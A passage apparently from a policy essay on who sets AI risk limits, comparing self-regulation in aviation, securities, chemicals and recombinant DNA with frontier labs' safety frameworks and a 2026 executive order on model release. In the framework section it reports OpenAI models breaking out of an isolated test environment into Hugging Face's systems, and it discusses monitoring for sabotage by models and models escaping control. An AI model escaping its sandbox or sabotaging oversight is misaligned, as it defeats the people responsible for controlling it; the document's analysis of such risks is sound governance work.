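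The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without pilot input. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing classed a false activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would recognise it and react within seconds. In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful at low speeds. The FAA staff who decided on pilot training did not know about the change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

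A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered its MCAS flight-control software. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of some 45 years, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Less than five months later, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union a day after that, both before the United States did. They could do so because American approval did not oblige them to accept the risk in their own airspace.

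In its final report, in September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of responding Boeing employees who did work on the FAA's behalf reported possible undue pressure. So the government had set the limits, but Boeing chose which one applied, through employees who depended on the company for their jobs.

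In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers but tightened the rules. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose systems like MCAS. The FAA may not delegate certification of a critical new design feature until it has reviewed the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond. In 2019, the agency had already taken back Boeing's authority to sign off on each finished MAX, and it returned part of that authority only in September 2025.

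### Securities

Stockbroking mainly puts customers' money at risk, not their lives, so it is useful here mostly for its legal structure. Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, set the main rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body, writes more detailed ones, inspects brokerage firms and punishes those that break the rules. Firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA. The SEC has to approve nearly all of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

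The arrangement has had serious failures. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, owned Nasdaq and policed it. In 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had enforced its rules poorly and that dealers had too much influence over it. The SEC required the NASD to give more seats to people from outside the industry. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public ones on its board by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when the NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006. The sale removed that conflict, but brokers would still have one if they controlled the board that regulates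 them. The SEC can refuse the request, a protection that a purely voluntary body lacks.

The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give to a body like FINRA. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a government body must generally supervise any private organisation that has a regulatory role under a statute, as National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024) explains. The classic case, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), concerned a 1935 law that let the largest coal producers and the miners' representatives agree on working hours that bound every other mine. The Supreme Court objected that this gave some companies power over their competitors. Congress rewrote the law so that boards of producers could only propose prices, which a federal commission could approve, change or reject. The Court upheld the new version in 1940.

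The brokerage firm Alpine Securities recently went to court over how much power FINRA can use without SEC review. FINRA had sanctioned the firm in 2022 and later tried to expel it in a fast-track proceeding. Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals Partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* (2024) reports that a district court found no constitutional problem because the SEC can review all of FINRA's decisions. In November 2024 an appeals court partly disagreed. An expelled firm has to stop trading at once, so it might go out of business before the SEC reviewed its case. The court therefore barred FINRA from carrying out an expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). It left open whether FINRA has too much executive power. Alpine Securities' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to take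 the case, and the Court declined in June 2025.

That same month, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund that a private company helps to run. The company calculates what carriers owe, but the Federal Communications Commission makes the decisions. The ruling confirmed that private bodies may do much public work if they remain subordinate to a government agency. It did not settle how closely an agency must supervise a private body that investigates and punishes people.

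FINRA also faces a challenge based on the right to a jury trial. In June 2026 another appeals court upheld its power over a brokerage owner who had never registered with it. The majority added that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury trial if he had raised the point in time, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

These limits apply to power that comes from a statute. If companies agree among themselves to follow certain rules, the doctrine does not require anyone to supervise them, although competition law may restrict what they can agree to. Private bodies that take on authority themselves can therefore face fewer constitutional checks than those that receive it from Congress.

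### Chemicals

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 by requiring American factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the figures. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. Nash points out that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

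Responsible Care had more than 100 recommended practices but set no required levels for pollution or risk. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress, without mandatory outside review. Regulators could still punish illegal pollution. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In 1994, Cunningham warned in *Policing Pollution* that the scheme was vulnerable to collective action problems. All members gained from a better reputation, including any that left the hard work to others.

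In a study published in 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the government's pollution figures to find out whether the code had worked. They covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The number of participating companies grew from 130 to 160 after the code began. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and each branch of the industry, they then estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit:

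relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A factory with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox averaged each company's factory scores, giving larger factories more weight, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

Members had started out dirtier than comparable companies, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test had little statistical power because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked worse than they were. The safest reading is that the code did not speed up its members' progress. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 the members kept improving at their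 old pace while the other companies sped up.

The study measured routine pollution because serious accidents were too rare to analyse. It therefore provides little evidence about whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely, which is the question most relevant to AI.

The industry eventually added outside verification to the programme and a way to discipline companies that fell short. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later credited these changes with a positive effect. The industry also abolished the programme's public advisory panel in 2000, according to a former member writing in Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*. He concluded that self-regulation had achieved part of what government rules would have, but not enough.

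### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds most American medical research, to consider writing guidelines. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

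About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Without accident data, they agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and to keep postponing the most dangerous work. In June 1976 the NIH turned this approach into guidelines that banned some experiments and set four levels of laboratory security, the strictest with airlocks and sealed cabinets. Local committees checked the work. Scientists who ignored the rules could lose their federal grants, as Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, did after he put recombinant genes into two patients abroad without approval in 1980. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines, although most said they would.

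Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for thinking about the consequences of their work but objected that they alone had decided to impose and then lift the moratorium. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda. When Harvard planned a high-security laboratory in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier research and appointed a board of residents that included a nurse, a structural engineer and a heating-oil dealer. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with more safeguards than the NIH required, and the council wrote the recommendation into law in 1977. The residents had no special knowledge of genetics, but they could question people who did, and both the university and the city accepted their decision.

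Congress considered several bills and passed none. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safe, and nobody ever traced an illness to the early research. If the experiments were harmless all along, the good outcome does not show that the precautions would have stopped a dangerous one, though scientists often cite Asilomar as a triumph of self-regulation. The case is better evidence that a profession can pause research for a few months, hand the problem to a public agency and resume under rules that loosen as people learn more.

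### Supervision, sanctions and shared exposure

These industries differ in too many ways for any single feature to explain why some did better than others. Still, it seems clear that a public supervisor helps only if it understands the work it oversees. The FAA had full legal power over Boeing but lacked the staff and information to use it well. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and can find out how each company is doing. These outsiders need not all be officials. Economists exposed the Nasdaq dealers and business professors tested Responsible Care, and both groups relied on data that companies could not keep secret.

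Sanctions mattered most when companies expected someone to use them. Nuclear plant operators took private criticism from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations more seriously because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close their plants. The threat of losing research grants gave researchers a similar reason to follow the National Institutes of Health's rules. The chemical industry's trade association could expel members, but they had no reason to fear that it would.

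Companies that would all suffer from one member's failure don't always regulate themselves strictly. Reactor owners and chemical companies both believed that a single disaster could discredit everyone in their industry, but only the reactor owners built a strict system of inspection. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when a whole industry suffers for failing to regulate itself, each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others. Nuclear power had fewer companies, so it was easier to see who was shirking. Reactor owners also shared the costs of accidents, whereas chemical companies mainly shared a reputation, which they could protect with advertising as well as with safer plants.

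### How closely AI resembles these industries

AI has roughly five frontier labs, even fewer companies than nuclear power had, so mutual inspection should be practical. But American electric companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they could tell one another about their mistakes without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and may gain business when a rival has to withdraw a model. They also have no common fund for accidents. Congress could create one like the nuclear industry's, which would give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' safety. However, a pool of five companies might not cover a catastrophe, and it would not compensate victims if the companies collapsed.

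The speed of AI development makes the aviation model harder to copy. The FAA took about five years to certify the 737 MAX and still misunderstood an important part of it. AI developers release new models every few months, so a regulator would probably have to rely on company staff even more than the FAA did. Some of the 2020 aviation reforms could help, such as having the regulator approve the company's testers and punishing managers who pressure them. The rule against handing over the review of critical new features would be difficult to apply, because so much of each frontier model is new. Boeing's classification problem would also arise with AI, because a strict public rule for dangerous models may never apply if developers decide for themselves whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

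AI also lacks the accident record from which aviation regulators derived their limit. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this as a main reason why numerical limits on AI risk are hard to implement, along with the possibility of failures that nobody has seen before. These problems mostly make a limit harder to check. An elected government could still say how much AI risk it will accept before anyone can measure that risk well, just as the NRC set its safety goals after only one serious accident at a US commercial power reactor. However, a limit that nobody can check might give false comfort, especially if companies choose the assumptions behind the risk estimates.

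Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numbers. Behrens and Özcan explain that a plant's operator must reduce each risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth, and must argue in a written safety case that it has done so. The regulator judges each plant separately. This approach could suit AI while risk estimates remain poor, but it depends heavily on officials who can tell whether a safety case is sound or just confidently written.

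Recombinant DNA research is the closest precedent for an industry that, like AI, has no record of disasters. Its scientists started with strict precautions and relaxed them as evidence came in, which is a sensible way to treat a new danger. But they could keep their bacteria inside a laboratory, whereas AI companies make money by letting the public use their models. The NIH also funded much of the research it regulated, so it could enforce its rules by withholding grants. Frontier AI developers get their money mainly from investors and customers, so no agency can control them that way.

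FINRA is the most direct model for an AI standards body, and the one the companies plan follows it. If Congress gave such a body the power to block releases, *Alpine* suggests that some of its orders might have to wait for review by a public agency. The wait would do little harm for ordinary penalties, but a delay in blocking a dangerous AI model could be serious, so the public agency would need its own emergency powers and enough technical staff to use them within days.

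## Danger thresholds: company safety frameworks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stated how much danger a reactor may add to the lives of people nearby. No American agency has done the same for AI, so frontier developers rely on thresholds in their own safety frameworks. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reached one of its thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. The company wrote that threshold, revised it in July and collected most of the evidence, and its executives will make most of the decisions that follow.

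### From METR's proposal to the Seoul commitments

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, began promoting this kind of policy in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea, explains the aim was to make companies work urgently on safety. A company that has declared a model unsafe to train without certain protections has a strong reason to build them in time. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024.

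That month, 16 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Their central promise, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), was to set out when a model's risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. The companies were asked to take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, but they chose their own thresholds, and the commitments included no penalties. In Green's terms, the companies' authority was still self-assumed, because the governments had endorsed company thresholds without granting any power that they could take back.

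### Threshold, test, safeguard and sign-off

A framework starts by describing a dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

The company then tests whether a model has that ability. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each set beforehand. It now argues from all the available evidence, which lets it respond to new dangers but leaves more to judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that this decision relied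 on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

If a model has reached the threshold, or the company can't rule it out, the company adds safeguards. At Anthropic's weapons threshold, these include filters on questions and answers, checks on customers who want exemptions, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of danger. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, because it could do serious harm before any customer has it. Executives then decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

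OpenAI went through these steps in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. In earlier tests, OpenAI models had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both this breach and Astra's possible Critical rating as grounds for securing the company's research systems and monitoring its models' written reasoning more widely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra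 was the company's first model at the Critical level.

The episode is good evidence that a framework can make a company spend money on safety and warn the public about a danger early. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework in those same weeks, so it could change the rules while applying their strictest level for the first time.

### The three companies' thresholds compared

Companies define the same danger in different ways. The table compares the thresholds for two dangers in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 policy and Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*. The OpenAI entries are for its Critical level.

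| Company | Cyber attack | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | AI progress at twice the pace expected without AI's help, or models that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost |
| OpenAI | A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, or an AI researcher better than any human |
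| Google DeepMind | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, or models that could replace a team of the company's AI researchers |

OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would result. Anterola and colleagues point out that one model could therefore reach OpenAI's lower level, High, without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. That might happen if the model could break into well-defended networks but criminals had little chance of using it. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic recognised that cyber abilities might need stronger safeguards but left the threshold undefined, and it dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It still tests for these abilities, but its policy doesn't specify what result would oblige it to act.

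Two of the research thresholds contain numbers. Anthropic's applies when progress doubles, while OpenAI's Critical level requires progress to be five times as fast. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the companies use different baselines and OpenAI also has a lower research threshold. Even so, a lab could pass Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's highest one. Neither framework derives its multiple from an estimate of how much faster progress could get before safety work fell behind.

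### Anthropic's research threshold in 2026

Anthropic measures progress by multiplying growth in computing power by gains in the efficiency of its methods. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81-fold. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a pace like that, finds it plausible that automated research explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

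This last condition became clearer on 8 July 2026, when Anthropic revised the definition. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI brought it back to the old pace. AI would then have doubled the speed of research, but the revised threshold would not be met because overall progress had not accelerated. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That is a sensible reason for the change. Still, a company can change the result by clarifying a definition, even if its evidence stays the same.

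According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic reported in August that it had not met the threshold, but was less confident of this than before. METR reviewed an unredacted copy of the report and calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the required 2 (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking it had not.

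Anthropic changed its answer on 10 November, saying in an amendment to the prospectus for its first public sale of shares that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A report it published a day earlier had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the report is about a single model, while the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

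Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. METR said that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models, so the public knows the conclusion but little of the evidence for it. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up rival developers, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one.

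Under the policy, reaching the threshold triggers a list of tasks. Anthropic plans to log all critical work on its models and have AI search the logs for sabotage by staff or by the models themselves. It also plans experimental security projects and more thorough tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. Under them, developers should make a strong argument that their model would not make anyone, including a state-backed team or a malicious employee, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, so reaching the threshold adds precautions but does not automatically stop any work.

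### Executives, boards and trustees

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to hold the company to its public mission. They also propose changes to the company's safety policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. The company revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as one that let the Trust demand an outside review of a risk report and veto the choice of reviewer. Another change restricted fully unredacted reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance could read them.

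The Trust's main power is over the board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the Trust generally elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The trustees own no shares in the company and choose new trustees themselves. In July 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. The prospectus also states that a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

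The Trust makes it harder for investors to push the company into a dangerous decision, and few rival companies have anything similar. But the public had no part in choosing the trustees and cannot remove them. On Erman and Furendal's account, the trustees might strengthen democratic values but could not decide on the public's behalf.

Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process. When OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation in 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that a safety committee of its non-profit parent could halt a release, even if the framework would allow it. The committee's members are still OpenAI directors, so the state strengthened an internal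 check without taking part in the decisions.

These checks depend on the staff who assess the risks. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders could not easily tell who was right, although the answer affects how much anyone should trust the company's assessments.

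Google DeepMind also leaves approval to internal committees. This is common in the industry, and many frameworks are vaguer than these three about who makes the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the 12 companies studied described no senior executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% on that point, and the median score was zero.

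### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Both OpenAI and Anthropic allow for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable protection. To do so, it must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

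Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", whatever other companies did. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this firmer promise with separate lists of what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay its work if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of competitors but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs. It says it might hold back in other cases too. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve.

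Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their chance to do safety research. This is plausible for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's model, refusing to provide it protects few people. The argument is much weaker for loss of control. A rival's unsafe model does not make Anthropic's model less likely to escape or sabotage its successor, so the risks from the two companies add together.

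Lower standards can also spread. If three developers' safeguards each stop 99% of attempted attacks and one developer drops to 90%, the others could drop to 92% and 93% and still truthfully say they were more protective than the first. Attackers would then get past those two seven or eight times as often as before. OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, raises a similar worry that other companies will follow Anthropic in loosening their commitments. It also credits the new policy with making Anthropic more open, though most of the information still comes from the company itself.

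### How much risk the frameworks accept

The frameworks are weakest at defining how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place. Capability thresholds only define when a company should start to worry. Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and the Canadian company Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

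The low totals partly reflect how new the field is. The study also assessed what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and it predates Anthropic's rewrite. But inexperience can't explain all of the gap, since a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Vague limits hide a judgement about what the public should put up with. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made such a judgement unusually openly in October 2026 when he spoke of accepting "some bad things". Many people would agree in principle, since societies tolerate deaths from cars and medicines, but they might disagree about how many bad things are too many and who should suffer them. Altman's knowledge of OpenAI's models does not settle either question.

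Anterola and colleagues propose a way to make the limits explicit. For cyber attacks and biological weapons, they would translate each company's threshold into expected harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain kind of cyber attack, that 1% succeed and that each success costs $10 million. A new model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate:

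- Without the model: 1,000 × 0.01 × $10 million = $100 million a year.
- With the model open to everyone: 2,000 × 0.02 × $10 million = $400 million a year.

The model adds $300 million of expected harm. The method then adjusts for how the company releases the model. If limiting it to vetted customers cut the added harm to a fifth, the figure would be $60 million. Publishing the weights could push the figure above $300 million, because users could remove the protections. Every company would have to meet a common minimum standard but could set a stricter one.

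The method makes it much easier to see what each company is accepting, but its inputs are still poor. Anterola and colleagues chose many of their values for illustration. Even the total cost of cybercrime is uncertain. The estimate is $500 billion a year, but the figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number. For AI research, they instead propose a limit based on the pace of progress, because faster progress could worsen many dangers at once.

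The elected legislatures of California and New York have already set part of the standard by defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Companies still decide what probability of such a disaster is acceptable, although a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance call for very different decisions.

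### Regulators and the European Code

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI argued in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to decide how much AI risk is acceptable. Because estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable, however, they advised companies to set their own risk thresholds, use these to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds in practice. Risk thresholds could play a more direct part as the estimates improved.

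The companies largely accept this in principle. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to act quickly and to strengthen the public bodies that test models. The companies justify setting thresholds themselves by arguing that nobody else can do it yet. Models' abilities change within months, much of the evidence is secret, and a model has to be judged against some standard even if no public one exists.

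That is a good argument for temporary company thresholds, but a less convincing reason for governments to wait, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals before it had precise risk estimates. Companies also control much of the information that regulators would need to become competent, so the argument could remain true for as long as companies withhold that information.

The European Union has taken a middle course. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Under the Code, a company must divide each major risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The company must explain why its tiers and safeguards keep the risk acceptable, leave a margin for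 error, and hold back the model if the risk is too high. It must also say whether and how governments or other outsiders influence these decisions.

The company still chooses the limit, but it has to defend its choice to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on these models. It can also tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company for refusing. This is close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, though a company can use its framework without the AI Office's prior approval. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices meet the Code and California's law, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions.

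If the AI Office has too few experts to raise objections, companies will in effect still set the limits, but an official body will appear to endorse them. The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. Anthropic's research threshold matters most for such models.

### The right to decide when a threshold is met

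Anthropic made the November 2026 decision itself, under a policy that gives its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on risk assessments. No statute set the threshold or specified what to do on reaching it. The two officers had this authority because the company owns its models and no public rule applied. Owning the models is a weak basis for deciding how quickly everyone else should have to adapt to more powerful AI.

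Inside the company, the board could have rewritten the policy or replaced the chief executive, and the Trust could have replaced most of the board. METR could publish its disagreement, which has some influence, because when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it expected the company to amend the public version afterwards. But METR had no power to make Anthropic slow down. Congress could give a federal agency that power, and the European Commission could act if the research led to a model on the EU market.

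The risk falls on people in every country, but Anthropic first disclosed the decision in a document written for prospective shareholders. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news page or safety policy page.

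## Release: Claude Mythos and the White House review of new models

When a company releases a model, its judgement about danger begins to affect everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic alone decided who could use Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. By July, White House officials were reportedly deciding which organisations could be the first to use new American models, although Congress had passed no law on the matter in the meantime.

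### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a software's makers have not yet discovered or fixed. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, it could do this in every major operating system and web browser. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) notes that Anthropic called the model too dangerous for public release. Under an arrangement it called Project Glasswing, the company instead gave access to a handful of organisations that run critical infrastructure and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems.

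The aim was to give defenders a head start. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and install it on every machine. Suppose a model can find a flaw in hospital software in a day, the software's maker needs 20 days to write a fix, and hospitals need another 20 to install it. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, the hospitals are exposed for 40 days. If defenders get it six weeks earlier, the hospitals have installed the fix before attackers get the model.

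A head start doesn't protect everyone equally. When the maker of a popular browser has access to the model, its fixes protect anyone who installs the update, but a water company that runs its own unusual software gains nothing unless it has access too. The restriction also didn't keep all unauthorised users out. Just Security noted reports later in April that some had got into Mythos and other Anthropic models.

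### Choosing whom to protect first

Just Security considered Anthropic's choices reasonable but objected that the public had to rely on the company's goodwill. Another developer might have sold such a model to everyone or published its weights, and no regulator could have stopped it. California's law gave officials no power to halt a release, and the European Commission could not yet enforce its rules on these models.

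Choosing partners also made Anthropic something like Pettit's doorkeeper, since it decided which organisations could repair their systems first. Anthropic had no duty to explain its priorities to those left waiting, as a government would if it handed out early doses of a scarce vaccine. It also had commercial reasons to favour some organisations over others. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, which ran a similar programme called Daybreak, often gave early access to major business customers. Large customers often run the systems on which most people depend, so this does not prove favouritism, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies chose them more for their business or for the importance of their systems.

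Anthropic made every part of this decision, from measuring the model's abilities to selecting its users. Its authority came from owning the model, which is a weak basis for deciding whose banks and hospitals get protection first. The company's directors could have changed the decision at any time, since Anthropic kept the weights, but no public body could have ordered a wider or narrower release. People who relied on systems outside the project bore much of the remaining risk and had no say in the decision, though an open release would probably have left them worse off.

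In June an OpenAI executive told Politico that no lab should make such decisions alone, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. By then the White House had begun to get involved.

### The June executive order

The Trump administration entered office promising to get the government out of the AI industry's way, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Mythos helped change that stance and partly inspired a draft order on AI safety, which Trump at first backed away from. Officials originally planned to ask for 90 days with each new model but cut this to 30, which reportedly did much to win over sceptical companies.

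Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. In it, the White House described a process with three stages:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its hacking ability.
2. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early.

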